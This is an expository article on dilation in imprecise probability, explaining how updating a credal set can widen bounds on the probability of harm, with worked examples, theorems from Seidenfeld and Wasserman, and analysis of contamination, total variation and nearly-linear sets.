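# Dilation: how new evidence can widen imprecise bounds on the probability of harm

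## Intervals for the probability of harm and what it means to update them

Dilation is an effect in imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a set usually gives a range of values for the probability of an event. For instance, the probability that a machine injures someone might lie between 2 and 5 percent. New evidence changes every distribution in the set, and the range changes with them. Dilation occurs when the range widens whichever result the evidence brings, although one would expect it to narrow or stay the same. Anyone can therefore work out before running a test that the range will be wider afterwards. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is a fault in the method or an accurate representation of ignorance. The argument matters in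 practice wherever an upper limit on the probability of harm determines whether a system may operate.

### Why anyone would use a set of distributions

Evidence often fixes some probabilities and leaves others open. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and people get hurt only if both fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But perhaps nobody has checked whether a single power cut would disable both. Then the chance of harm could be as high as 0.1, if the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, or as low as 0, if the two never fail at the same time. In general, if one event has probability *a* and another has probability *b*, the probability that both occur can lie anywhere in this range:

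$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both})\ \le\ \min(a,\ b)$$

Picking one number inside the range means assuming a relationship between the events for which there is no evidence. Pedersen and Wheeler stress in *Demystifying Dilation* that such intervals are ordinary and appear as soon as some information is missing.

Intervals can also come from disagreement among experts. Averaging the experts' opinions can misstate what they agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two experts who both regard X and Y as independent. One gives each event probability 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions puts the probability that both occur at 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4, so the average contains a correlation that neither expert believes in. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a set containing both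 opinions describes such a group better than any single compromise.

Statisticians usually use sets of probabilities because they doubt the prior, the distribution they start from before seeing data. Constantinos Goutis, in a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), remarked that practitioners are busy and unlikely to think through the uncountably many probabilities that a full prior demands. Robust Bayesian statisticians therefore repeat the analysis with every prior near a plausible one and look at the spread of answers. A set can also record how much evidence there is. Under the ordinary approach, heads gets probability 1/2 both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. With sets, the first coin can keep its 1/2 while the untossed coin gets the whole range from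 0 to 1.

### Credal sets, harm bounds and certificates

A standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. There are 61 possible contents, from no blue marbles to sixty, and each gives a distribution for the colour of a marble drawn at random: 1/3 for red, some number *t* for blue, and 2/3 − *t* for yellow. Together with all their weighted averages, these distributions form a *credal set*. The term is Levi's, and it usually means a set of distributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Convexity brings the two experts' average back into the set, but it does not change the intervals, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged.

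The *lower probability* of an event A, written $\underline{P}(A)$, is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives to A. The *upper probability*, $\overline{P}(A)$, is the largest. The lower probabilities of all events determine the upper ones, since $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. For the urn, red has lower and upper probability 1/3, and blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. "Not red" has a probability of exactly 2/3, although neither blue nor yellow has a precise probability. If the number of red marbles were also unknown, every colour would get the *vacuous interval* from 0 to 1, which places no constraint on the event's probability. A *partition* is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. Red, blue and yellow form a partition of the possible draws, as do "yellow" and "not yellow". In what follows, the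 partition is the list of possible results of a piece of evidence.

A *harm bound* is the upper probability of a specified harm H, computed from a stated credal set. A *certificate* is a statement that $\overline{P}(H) \le \tau$ for that set, where τ is a stated threshold. Neither is very informative unless the set is specified. For the plant with two safeguards and a threshold of 0.05, an engineer who admits only the distribution with independent failures gets a harm bound of 0.01 and can issue the certificate. A colleague who admits every form of dependence gets 0.1, which is above the threshold, and so cannot issue it. Both calculate their bounds correctly from the same failure data, but they use different credal sets.

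*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check for AI systems. It treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, derives upper bounds on its probability, and has a verifier compare the bound with an acceptable level before the system acts. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only the correct member sees. The highest harm probability given by any member is a safe limit because it cannot be lower than the correct member's. The paper's actual bounds also weigh each theory by its plausibility given the data, and they hold only with some probability. They require the true theory to have had some weight at the start. A harm bound from a credal set has a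 similar weakness. If the true chance of harm exceeds what every member of the set allows, the certificate can be formally correct and still falsely reassuring.

### Updating one distribution, then a whole set

With a single distribution, Bayes' rule governs learning. After evidence B, the new probability of A is P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), the share of B's probability in which A also occurs. The old and new probabilities are tied together by the law of total probability. For a partition B₁, …, Bₙ,

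$$P(A) = P(A \mid B_1)\,P(B_1) + \dots + P(A \mid B_n)\,P(B_n)$$

The weights P(Bᵢ) add up to 1, so the prior probability is a weighted average of the posterior ones and cannot lie below or above all of them. With a single prior, therefore, if one result of a test would raise the probability of harm, some other possible result must lower it. Gong and Meng (2017) note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that when there are two outcomes, B makes A more probable exactly when not-B makes it less probable.

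The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, then take the smallest and largest results. Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule. It is straightforward when every member gives every possible outcome a positive probability, as I assume here.

Suppose several engineers disagree about whether a component will fail in service, and their probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.6. They agree that an inspection raises an alarm for 90 percent of the components that would fail and 10 percent of those that would not. If the inspection raises no alarm, the probability of failure falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, for the most optimistic engineer and to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14, for the most pessimistic. The table gives the updated probabilities for both possible inspection results, for these engineers and for a second group who start from much lower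 values.

| Range before the inspection | After no alarm | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.006 | 0.08 to 0.32 |

In the first row, the range narrows under either result. In the second, it narrows if there is no alarm and widens if there is one. The widening makes sense because an alarm is surprising to people who thought failure very unlikely, and it makes small differences between their starting probabilities matter much more.

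Even in the first row, one new range has moved down and the other up, and neither lies inside the old one. This follows from the law of total probability. Suppose every updated interval lay inside the original. Then the member of the credal set that gives A its lower probability would have posteriors all at or above its prior. Since they average to the prior, they would all have to equal it. The same applies to the member at the upper end, so the interval could not change. Contraction, in which the interval narrows inside its old limits whatever the evidence turns out to be, is therefore impossible here. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives one of the rather special exceptions, which has infinitely many outcomes and a set of probabilities strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

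The law does not similarly rule out widening. Each member still has to rise under some outcomes and fall under others, but if some members rise under one test result and others rise under the other, each result moves some members up and others down. This can push both ends of the interval outward. But if the members' probabilities for A were already widely spread, the movements may be too small to pass the old limits.

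Bayes' rule updates the credal set, not the intervals. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, describes two credal sets for a tossed soup can, which may land on its top, its bottom or its side. Both sets give the same interval for each outcome, including 0.25 to 0.60 for the side. If someone learns that the can did not land on the end Wheeler labels heads, updating raises the side's upper probability to 0.80 under one set and about 0.71 under the other. A certificate that reports only an interval therefore leaves out the credal set needed to update it.

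### The definition of dilation and its early history

A partition B₁, …, Bₙ *dilates* an event A when, for every outcome Bᵢ,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B_i) \le \underline{P}(A) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A \mid B_i)$$

and at least one of these inequalities is strict for at least one outcome. In words, every updated interval contains the original, and at least one is wider. Dilation is *strict* when both inequalities are strict for every outcome, so that both ends move outward whatever happens. For a harm bound, strict dilation means that the bound rises even if the test gives the result everyone was hoping for. The second row of the table does not qualify, because the range of 0.08 to 0.32 after an alarm does not contain the original 0.01 to 0.05.

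Papers use the term "dilation" differently, which can cause confusion when comparing theorems. Wasserman and Seidenfeld use it only when at least one end of the interval moves under every outcome. Pedersen and Wheeler reserve it for the strict form and call the weakest version "pseudo-dilation". Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, also use "dilates" in the strict sense.

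Dilation was discovered through an argument about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under certain assumptions, free evidence is worth having before a decision. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out to Good that this result can fail for sets of probabilities, and Good's 1974 reply, "A little learning can be dangerous", is the first published record of dilation. In applied work, Lavine found the effect in predictions based on an exponential distribution, in a 1987 thesis. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann found it in an expert system a few years later and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

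Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* contains what became the standard example of dilation, two tosses of a fair coin with an unknown connection between them. In the first systematic study, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman investigated when dilation occurs and identified a class of credal sets immune to it. Many philosophers encountered the subject only after 2010, through a coin puzzle by Roger White.

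## How unknown dependence makes every updated interval wider

### Two fair coins with an unknown link

Walley's example uses two coin tosses. Each lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, but nobody knows how the second depends on the first. Someone might be rigging the second toss to match the first, rigging it to differ, or leaving it alone. Let β be the probability that both tosses land heads. It can be any number from 0, where the tosses always differ, to 1/2, where they always match. Each value of β corresponds to one distribution in the credal set.

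Every one of these distributions gives the second toss a probability of 1/2 for heads. Suppose the first toss then lands heads. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{second heads} \mid \text{first heads}) = \frac{\beta}{1/2} = 2\beta$$

which runs from 0 to 1 as β runs from 0 to 1/2. If the first toss lands tails, the probability is (1/2 − β)/(1/2) = 1 − 2β, which covers the same range. The second toss therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the vacuous interval whichever way the first one lands.

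Pedersen and Wheeler explain the two ends of the interval as opposing hypotheses, one that the tosses always match and the other that they always differ. Before the first toss, the second coin has an even chance of heads under both hypotheses, so it makes no difference which is right. Once the observer sees how the first coin landed, the two hypotheses imply opposite results for the second. The prediction then depends entirely on the rigging, about which the observer still knows nothing.

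A medical example from Gong and Meng has the same structure. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a trial in which one of them, chosen at random, gets treatment I and the other gets treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, whichever treatment works better. Once the assignment is announced, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because it depends on which treatment works better for these patients, and nobody has any information about that.

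Goutis, commenting on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, compared the probability of a single event to a projection of the joint distribution of event and evidence. A wide object can cast a shadow that is only a point if the light comes from the right direction. Similarly, the probability of heads on the second toss can be precise even though the probability of two heads could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

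### Harm and an alarm

The calculation is just as easy when the two events are not equally likely. Suppose a harm H has a known probability *r* and an alarm sounds with a known probability *c*, but nobody knows how the two are related. Dividing the limits for two events occurring together by the probability of the alarm gives the updated interval:

$$\frac{\max(0,\ r+c-1)}{c}\ \le\ P(H \mid \text{alarm})\ \le\ \frac{\min(r,\ c)}{c}$$

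The same formula applies to silence, with 1 − c in place of c. The table shows the results for a harm probability of 0.001.

| Probability of an alarm | Harm interval after an alarm | Harm interval after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.002 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to about 0.00101 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 1 | 0 to about 0.001001 |

Strict dilation occurs in every row, and would occur for any other r and c strictly between 0 and 1. The new upper probability is the smaller of r/c and 1, both of which are greater than r. The new lower probability is the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − r)/c, both of which are less than r.

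It may seem odd that silence raises the harm bound at all. The reason is that the credal set includes distributions under which the alarm tends to fail exactly when it is needed, perhaps because the fault that injures people also cuts power to the sensor. Here are three of the distributions for c = 0.01:

| Relationship between harm and alarm | P(harm) after an alarm | P(harm) after silence |
|---|---|---|
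| Every harm comes with an alarm | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harm and alarm are independent | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| No harm ever comes with an alarm | 0 | about 0.00101 |

The harm bound after an alarm comes from the first row, and the bound after silence comes from the last. No single distribution produces both. By the law of total probability, 0.01 times the middle column plus 0.99 times the right-hand column must equal 0.001 in every row. Putting the two bounds, 0.1 and 0.00101, into the same sum gives 0.002, twice the actual probability of harm. Each bound assumes that all the harm falls under the observed outcome, so the sum counts the harm twice. With *n* possible outcomes, each at least as likely as the harm, the sum would be *n* times r.

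Evidence that seems irrelevant to the harm can also widen the interval. Suppose an inspector reads the last three digits of a machine's serial number, and each of the thousand possible endings has probability 0.001. If the credal set allows every possible relationship between the digits and the harm, the harm interval becomes 0 to 1 whatever the inspector reads. Almost everyone would reject that credal set because they would judge the digits to be unrelated to the harm. But the set has to include that judgment explicitly, because the marginal probabilities of the digits and the harm do not imply it.

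### A limit on how far the harm bound can rise

A simple inequality limits the damage for any credal set, whether or not the probabilities of harm and evidence are precise. For each member P of the set and any evidence B,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)} \le \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \le \frac{\overline{P}(A)}{\underline{P}(B)}$$

The first inequality holds because A and B cannot occur together more often than A occurs. The second replaces the numerator with its largest possible value and the denominator with its smallest. Since this is true of every member, it is true of the upper probability:

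$$\overline{P}(A \mid B) \le \frac{\overline{P}(A)}{\underline{P}(B)}$$

The cap requires the evidence to have positive lower probability. A result with probability at least 1/2 under every member of the credal set can at most double the harm bound. A result whose lower probability is 0.99 can raise it by at most about 1 percent. Both bounds in the table for c = 0.01 equal the cap, so no tighter limit could hold for all credal sets.

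The cap is looser when the alarm's probability is uncertain. If that probability lies between 0.005 and 0.02, the cap is 0.001/0.005 = 0.2 after an alarm and 0.001/0.98, or about 0.00102, after silence. If the evidence's lower probability is smaller than the harm's upper probability, the cap exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Detailed evidence is therefore a bigger problem than coarse evidence, because a long list of possible outcomes has to include some improbable ones.

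### Dilation requires doubt about the direction of dependence

Theorems 2.1 to 2.4 in Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 paper are about when dilation occurs, and they mostly concern correlation. Two events A and B are positively correlated under a distribution P if P(A ∩ B) is greater than P(A)P(B), which means that learning B makes A more probable. They are negatively correlated if P(A ∩ B) is smaller than P(A)P(B), and independent if the two quantities are equal.

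By Theorem 2.1, if a partition dilates A and the credal set is closed and convex, then for each outcome B in the partition, some member of the set makes A and B independent. The proof is short. Take a member P₁ that gives A its highest probability after B. Dilation means that this value is at least as high as the old upper probability of A, so

$$P_1(A \mid B) = \overline{P}(A \mid B) \ge \overline{P}(A) \ge P_1(A)$$

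Hence A and B are positively correlated or independent under P₁. By the same reasoning, they are negatively correlated or independent under a member P₀ that gives A its lowest probability given B. Every mixture of P₀ and P₁ is in the credal set because the set is convex. As the weight on P₁ increases from 0 to 1, the difference P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B) changes continuously from zero or less to zero or more, so it equals zero for some mixture. A and B are independent under that mixture.

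Theorem 2.2 follows from the first half of the argument. When dilation is strict, the inequalities are strict too, so A and B are positively correlated under every member that attains the new upper probability and negatively correlated under every member that attains the new lower one.

These theorems can rule dilation out. It cannot occur if every member of the set makes A and B correlated in the same direction, whether positive or negative. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 and the probability of an alarm is 0.01, and engineers establish that an alarm at least doubles the probability of harm but do not know the exact increase. The interval after an alarm is now 0.002 to 0.1. The interval after silence is 0 to about 0.00099, so silence slightly lowers the upper bound on harm from the original 0.001.

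If the engineers can establish only that an alarm never makes harm less likely, the alarm and the harm could still be independent. The probability of harm then lies between 0.001 and 0.1 after an alarm, and between 0 and 0.001 after silence. Both intervals contain the original value, so this is still dilation, though not strict dilation. But silence no longer raises the upper bound on the probability of harm. To prevent that rise, the engineers need to rule out an alarm that makes harm less likely, but they don't need to know how good the alarm is.

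### What it takes to know that two events are independent

Complete independence also prevents dilation. If A and B are independent under every member of the credal set, then P(A | B) = P(A) for every member, and the interval does not change. Pedersen and Wheeler think critics of imprecise probability have often overlooked this. In their view, the most dramatic supposed cases of dilation involve events that sound unrelated but that the credal set allows to be dependent.

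It is possible to know about independence and then lose it when writing the model down. Suppose A and B each have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and are independent under every member. Learning B leaves the interval for A at 0.4 to 0.6. Now suppose someone stores only the lower and upper probabilities of every event that can be built from A and B, and later reconstructs the credal set as all distributions within those limits. The reconstructed set includes this one:

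| | B occurs | B does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| A does not occur | 0.16 | 0.24 |

One probability distribution within all the stored limits gives A a probability of 0.28/0.44, or about 0.64, after B occurs. By symmetry, the interval for A widens to about 0.36 to 0.64 whether or not B occurs. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) treats this as a general weakness of storing lower probabilities, which can usually express this kind of independence only in degenerate cases.

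An unchanged interval, however, does not prove that the events are independent. In an example from Pedersen and Wheeler, an announcer reports each toss of a thick coin as black or white. The coin lands on its black side with probability 0.3, on its white side with probability 0.3, and otherwise on its unpainted edge, in which case the announcer picks a colour for unknown reasons. The probability of a black report is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7. Pedersen and Wheeler build a credal set in which this interval stays the same whatever colour the announcer reports for the other toss, even though some distributions in the set link the two colours. For instance, both tosses could have probability 0.5 for black, with the second rising to 0.6 when the first is black and falling to 0.4 when it is white, both of which are still inside the interval. Pedersen and Wheeler call the tosses epistemically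 independent because the interval does not change, but not stochastically independent, which would require independence under every distribution in the set.

### A sufficient condition, and the trouble with coin flips

Theorem 2.3 guarantees strict dilation if two conditions hold for every outcome B. At least one member that gives A its prior lower probability must make A and B negatively correlated, and at least one that gives A its prior upper probability must make them positively correlated. Learning B then moves the first member's probability for A below the old interval and the second's above it, so the updated interval extends further at both ends.

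The condition is very easy to satisfy if A starts with a precise probability, because every member is then at both the top and the bottom of the interval. For each outcome, one member with positive correlation and one with negative correlation are enough, and Theorem 2.2 shows that they are also necessary. Any change in a member's probability for A takes it outside the old interval, which explains why the best-known examples begin with a fair coin.

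Theorem 2.4 is more worrying for anyone who hopes to avoid dilation altogether. Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate it with an example in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. An event G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and someone tosses a fair coin that is independent of G under every member of the set. Let E be the event that either G occurs and the coin lands heads, or G does not occur and the coin lands tails. If G has probability *g*, then E has probability g/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1/2, whatever g is. But after heads, E occurs exactly when G does, and after tails, E occurs exactly when G does not. In both cases, the probability of E goes from exactly 1/2 to an interval of 0.1 to 0.9.

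This is consistent with the rule about independence. The coin is independent of G, but the probability of E after heads is g, so E and the coin are independent only for a member with g = 1/2.

The theorem extends this to any event whose lower and upper probabilities differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the model includes a fair coin and a suitably biased coin, both independent of the event and of each other, the fair coin dilates some event. The biased coin is needed when the original interval does not contain 1/2. Suppose G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the biased coin lands heads with probability 0.375. Then the event "G occurs or the biased coin lands heads" has a probability between 0.4375 and 0.5625. Before the fair coin is tossed, the probability that it will land heads if and only if this event occurs is exactly 1/2. After either result of the toss, that probability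 widens to between 0.4375 and 0.5625.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that anyone who insists on immunity from dilation and accepts that fair coins exist has to give up nontrivial upper and lower probabilities. The result holds even for credal sets that are immune to dilation before the coins are added, such as certain density ratio sets. Its practical importance is less clear because, as they also point out, the events that dilate may not interest anyone. A safety engineer wants to know whether a harm will occur, and has little reason to ask whether the harm will match a coin toss. Theorem 2.4 does not imply that the bounds on the probability of the harm itself will widen when ordinary test results arrive.

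### The search for an exact condition

Theorems 2.1 and 2.2 give necessary conditions for dilation, and Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient one. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler tried to find a single condition that was both. They required A and B to be negatively correlated under every member whose updated probability for A is within some small distance of the new lower probability, and positively correlated under every member for which it is near the new upper probability. They argued that the partition strictly dilates A if and only if this holds for every outcome. Their 2015 paper offered a more general version that was stricter about how small the distance must be.

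Nielsen and Stewart showed that both versions are wrong. Their counterexample has four possible states and a credal set consisting of two distributions and all their mixtures. The event A contains the first two states. The partition divides the states into E₁, which contains the first and third, and E₂, which contains the second and fourth.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | P(A) | P(A) after E₁ | P(A) after E₂ |
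|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/24 | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
| P₁ | 5/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 17/24 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.056 |

The original interval for A is 0.25 to 0.625. After E₁ it is 0.273 to 0.833, which no longer includes 0.25, so there is no dilation, even though the correlations are exactly as Pedersen and Wheeler required. P₀ gives the lowest probability after E₁. Under P₀, the probability of A falls from 0.625 to 0.273, and the distributions close to P₀ behave similarly. But 0.625 is the top of the original interval, so even this large fall leaves the probability above the original lower bound of 0.25.

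In the original proof, Pedersen and Wheeler confused probabilities before and after the evidence. A crucial step required a distribution whose *updated* probability for A was close to the new lower limit. They used one whose *prior* probability for A was close to that limit, which need not be the same distribution.

Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the theorem. The original condition compared each member's updated probability with that member's own prior, whereas the new one compares it with the lower and upper probabilities of the whole set. The repaired condition is correct for finitely many outcomes, but it comes close to restating the definition of dilation. It also loses most of the original's appeal, which was that one could recognise dilation from correlations alone.

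Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already published an exact condition for partitions with two outcomes in 1994. It depends on each member's starting probability as well as on whether that probability rises or falls. In the counterexample, P₀'s probability for A would fall below the old interval only if it were multiplied by less than 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. Updating on E₁ multiplies it by about 0.44, so it stays just above the interval's lower bound.

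The same four states also show that dilation can work in only one direction. Learning whether E₁ or E₂ occurred does not dilate A, but learning whether A occurred does dilate E₁. The interval for E₁ is initially 0.25 to about 0.46, and it becomes 0.2 to 0.83 if A occurs and 0.06 to 0.89 if it does not. (The 2019 paper prints 1/8 for the 0.06 bound, but its own distributions give 1/18.) Correlation is symmetric, because if A makes E₁ more likely under some distribution, E₁ also makes A more likely. A condition based only on the sign of the correlations therefore cannot distinguish the two directions.

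Theorems 2.1 to 2.4 do not depend on the faulty proof, and Nielsen and Stewart confirm that Pedersen and Wheeler's proposed condition is necessary but not sufficient for strict dilation. Agreement about the direction of dependence can therefore still rule out dilation. When the members disagree about the direction and the starting interval is wide, one generally has to calculate the updated intervals and compare them with the original.

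## Which credal sets dilate, and by how much

The calculation is much shorter for the most commonly used credal sets. Each consists of a reference distribution R, such as the output of a risk model, and every distribution that counts as close to it. The definition of "close" strongly affects how the bounds respond to evidence.

### Contamination sets

Suppose an engineer trusts a risk model 99 percent of the time and has no idea what happens in the other 1 percent. A *contamination set* represents this doubt by including every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the reference distribution R and weight ε to any distribution, here with ε = 0.01. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it for datasets in which a small fraction of the samples come from an unknown source. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) applies it to decisions and equivalently describes the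 set as all distributions that give every event at least 1 − ε times its probability under R.

An event A is least probable when the unknown part never produces it, and most probable when the unknown part always does. Unless A is impossible or certain, its bounds are therefore

$$\underline{P}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)R(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)R(A)+\varepsilon$$

After evidence B, the probability of A is highest if the whole unknown part falls where A and B both occur. It is lowest if the unknown part falls where B occurs without A. Bayes' rule then gives

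$$\underline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R(A\cap B)}{(1-\varepsilon)R(B)+\varepsilon}, \qquad \overline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R(A\cap B)+\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)R(B)+\varepsilon}$$

The interval had width ε before the evidence. Subtracting that from the new width leaves an increase of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)R(\text{not }B)}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)R(B)}$$

Because the event A does not appear in this expression, the interval widens by the same amount for every event that B leaves undecided, however informative B is about it. With a contamination set, therefore, no result can narrow the interval unless it settles the question completely. By contrast, the engineers who started between 0.2 and 0.6 had a narrower range after either inspection result.

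If a harm has reference probability 0.001 and ε = 0.01, its probability interval is 0.00099 to 0.01099. Suppose a fair coin, independent of the harm under R, is then tossed. Whether it lands heads or tails, the interval becomes about 0.00098 to 0.0208, so the upper bound almost doubles.

The coin matters because the set includes distributions in which the unmodelled hazards occur only with heads. Under those distributions, seeing heads eliminates half of the reference part and none of the unknown part, so the unknown part's share rises from 0.01 to about 0.0198. Other distributions in the set link the hazards to tails in the same way. An engineer who is sure that the coin is unrelated to any hazard, modelled or not, has to exclude these distributions from the set.

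Less probable evidence widens the bounds more. Suppose the inspector reads the last three digits of a serial number, and R makes the thousand possible endings equally likely and independent of the harm. The upper bound on the probability of harm then rises from 0.011 to 0.91, whatever the digits are.

### When the widening counts as dilation

Dilation requires the new interval to contain the old one, not just to be wider. For contamination sets, learning B raises the upper probability of A exactly when R(A | not B) is below the old upper probability. This is because the member that puts the whole unknown part where A and B both occur gives A both its old upper probability and its new one, and agrees with R if B does not occur. By the law of total probability, the old upper probability is therefore a weighted average of the new one and R(A | not B). The same reasoning works at the lower end.

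Strict dilation therefore occurs if and only if, for every outcome B, R(A | not B) lies strictly inside the original interval. In terms of correlation, the condition is

$$-\varepsilon R(\text{not }A)R(\text{not }B) < R(A\cap B)-R(A)R(B) < \varepsilon R(A)R(\text{not }B)$$

Wasserman and Seidenfeld summarise the condition for dilation as A and B being sufficiently independent. The smaller ε is, the closer to independence they must be, but if they are exactly independent under R, any positive ε produces dilation. When R is a continuous distribution on a line, such pairs of events always exist, so the set can dilate however small a positive ε is.

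For a test with two results, the condition requires the reference probability of harm to stay inside the original interval whichever result occurs. The next table compares the coin with two alarms. The weak alarm sounds 5 percent of the time and catches half of all harms. The strong alarm catches 90 percent of harms and sounds on 1 percent of harmless occasions. The original interval is 0.00099 to 0.01099.

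| Evidence | Harm interval after heads or an alarm | Harm interval after tails or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.00098 to 0.0208 | 0.00098 to 0.0208 |
| Weak alarm | 0.0083 to 0.18 | 0.00052 to 0.01104 |
| Strong alarm | 0.043 to 0.52 | 0.0001 to 0.0102 |

The weak alarm does not dilate the probability of harm, because the interval after an alarm excludes the original lower bound of 0.00099. But the upper bound rises even when the alarm stays silent, from 0.01099 to 0.01104, although silence roughly halves the reference probability. A test can thus raise the upper bound under every result without causing dilation, so anyone who maintains a certificate needs to check that bound separately.

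Silence from the strong alarm lowers the harm bound only to 0.0102. No inconclusive result from any test could lower it to 0.01, because the unknown part's share starts at ε and can only grow. This set therefore rules out a certificate with a threshold of 0.01 or less before any testing begins.

### Total variation sets and atomic bounds

A *total variation set* contains every distribution that differs from R by at most ε on every event. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) connects it to Huber's model, in which a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source, so the distribution of the data is at most ε away from the uncontaminated one. The total variation set is larger than the contamination set with the same ε because it also includes distributions that give rare events zero probability.

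The interval for A is R(A) ± ε, cut off at 0 and 1. After evidence B it is R(A | B) ± ε/R(B), with the same cut-offs. The extreme members of the set move ε of probability between the part of B where A occurs and the part where it does not, and ε is a larger share of B than of the whole space. For the harm and the coin, the interval widens from [0, 0.011] to [0, 0.021]. This is dilation but not strict dilation, since the lower end cannot fall below 0. If none of the bounds reaches 0 or 1, the test for strict dilation is the same as for contamination sets.

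*Atomic-bound sets* place separate limits on the probability of each individual state, or atom. Suppose each state combines harm or no harm with a coin landing heads or tails. Each harmful state has a probability between 0.0004 and 0.0006, and each harmless one between 0.45 and 0.55. The probability of harm is then between 0.0008 and 0.0012, and seeing either result of the toss widens this range to between about 0.00073 and 0.00133. This is strict dilation, but it raises the upper bound on harm by only 11 percent, because the limits on the harmful states are tight and leave no spare 1 percent of probability that could all be harm.

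An atomic-bound set with only lower limits is a contamination set. The lower limits add up to 1 − ε, and the remaining probability, ε, can be divided among the outcomes in any way.

### The nearly-linear family and the extent of dilation

Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, treat several of these sets together. In the main part of their family, every event that is neither impossible nor certain has the bounds

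$$\underline{P}(A)=\max(bR(A)+a,\ 0), \qquad \overline{P}(A)=\min(bR(A)+c,\ 1)$$

where b is positive, a is at most 0, a + b is between 0 and 1, and c = 1 − a − b. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 − ε gives the contamination set, and setting b = 1 and a = −ε gives the total variation set. A third choice, b = 1 + δ and a = −δ, gives the *pari-mutuel model*, whose name comes from betting. Its upper probability is simply 1 + δ times the reference probability, like a price that includes a bookmaker's margin.

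The formulas have the same form after updating. If no bound is at 0 or 1, updating divides the width of the interval by 1 − b·R(not B). For a fair coin, this multiplies the width by about 1.98 in the contamination set, by 2 in the total variation set, and by 2.22 in the pari-mutuel model with δ = 0.1. Pelessoni and Vicig call a widening under every result "imprecision increase", and dilation is a special case of it.

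Pelessoni and Vicig measure dilation using the *extent of dilation*, which Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman introduced in the 1990s. It is the smallest increase in width over all possible outcomes. Ordinarily, when no bound is at 0 or 1, the smallest increase comes from the outcome with the highest reference probability. For a contamination set, the extent is then the earlier formula for the extra width, evaluated at that outcome, which gives 0.0098 for the coin.

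A small extent can be misleading in safety work. Suppose an irrelevant inspection has two possible results, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the common result widens the harm interval by 0.0001 and the rare one widens it by 0.49. The extent is 0.0001, but once in a hundred inspections the harm bound jumps to about 0.5.

### Merging outcomes does not remove dilation

Reporting evidence less precisely may not prevent dilation. For contamination sets, Wasserman and Seidenfeld state that whenever a partition with many outcomes dilates an event, at least one way of merging those outcomes into two groups also dilates it.

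The test above explains why. Dilation means that R(A | not B) is inside the old interval for every outcome B. If R(A | B) is also inside it for some outcome B, then the two-way partition "B or not B" dilates A. Otherwise, R(A | B) is outside the interval for every outcome. These values average to R(A), which is inside, so at least one is too low and at least one is too high. We can merge a low outcome with a high one. The remaining outcomes, taken together, must then give A a reference probability inside the interval. It can't be too low, because adding the low outcome to them gives a probability inside the interval, and it can't be too high, because adding the high outcome does too. So the merged partition still dilates A, with one fewer outcome. Repeating this step eventually gives a two-way partition that dilates A.

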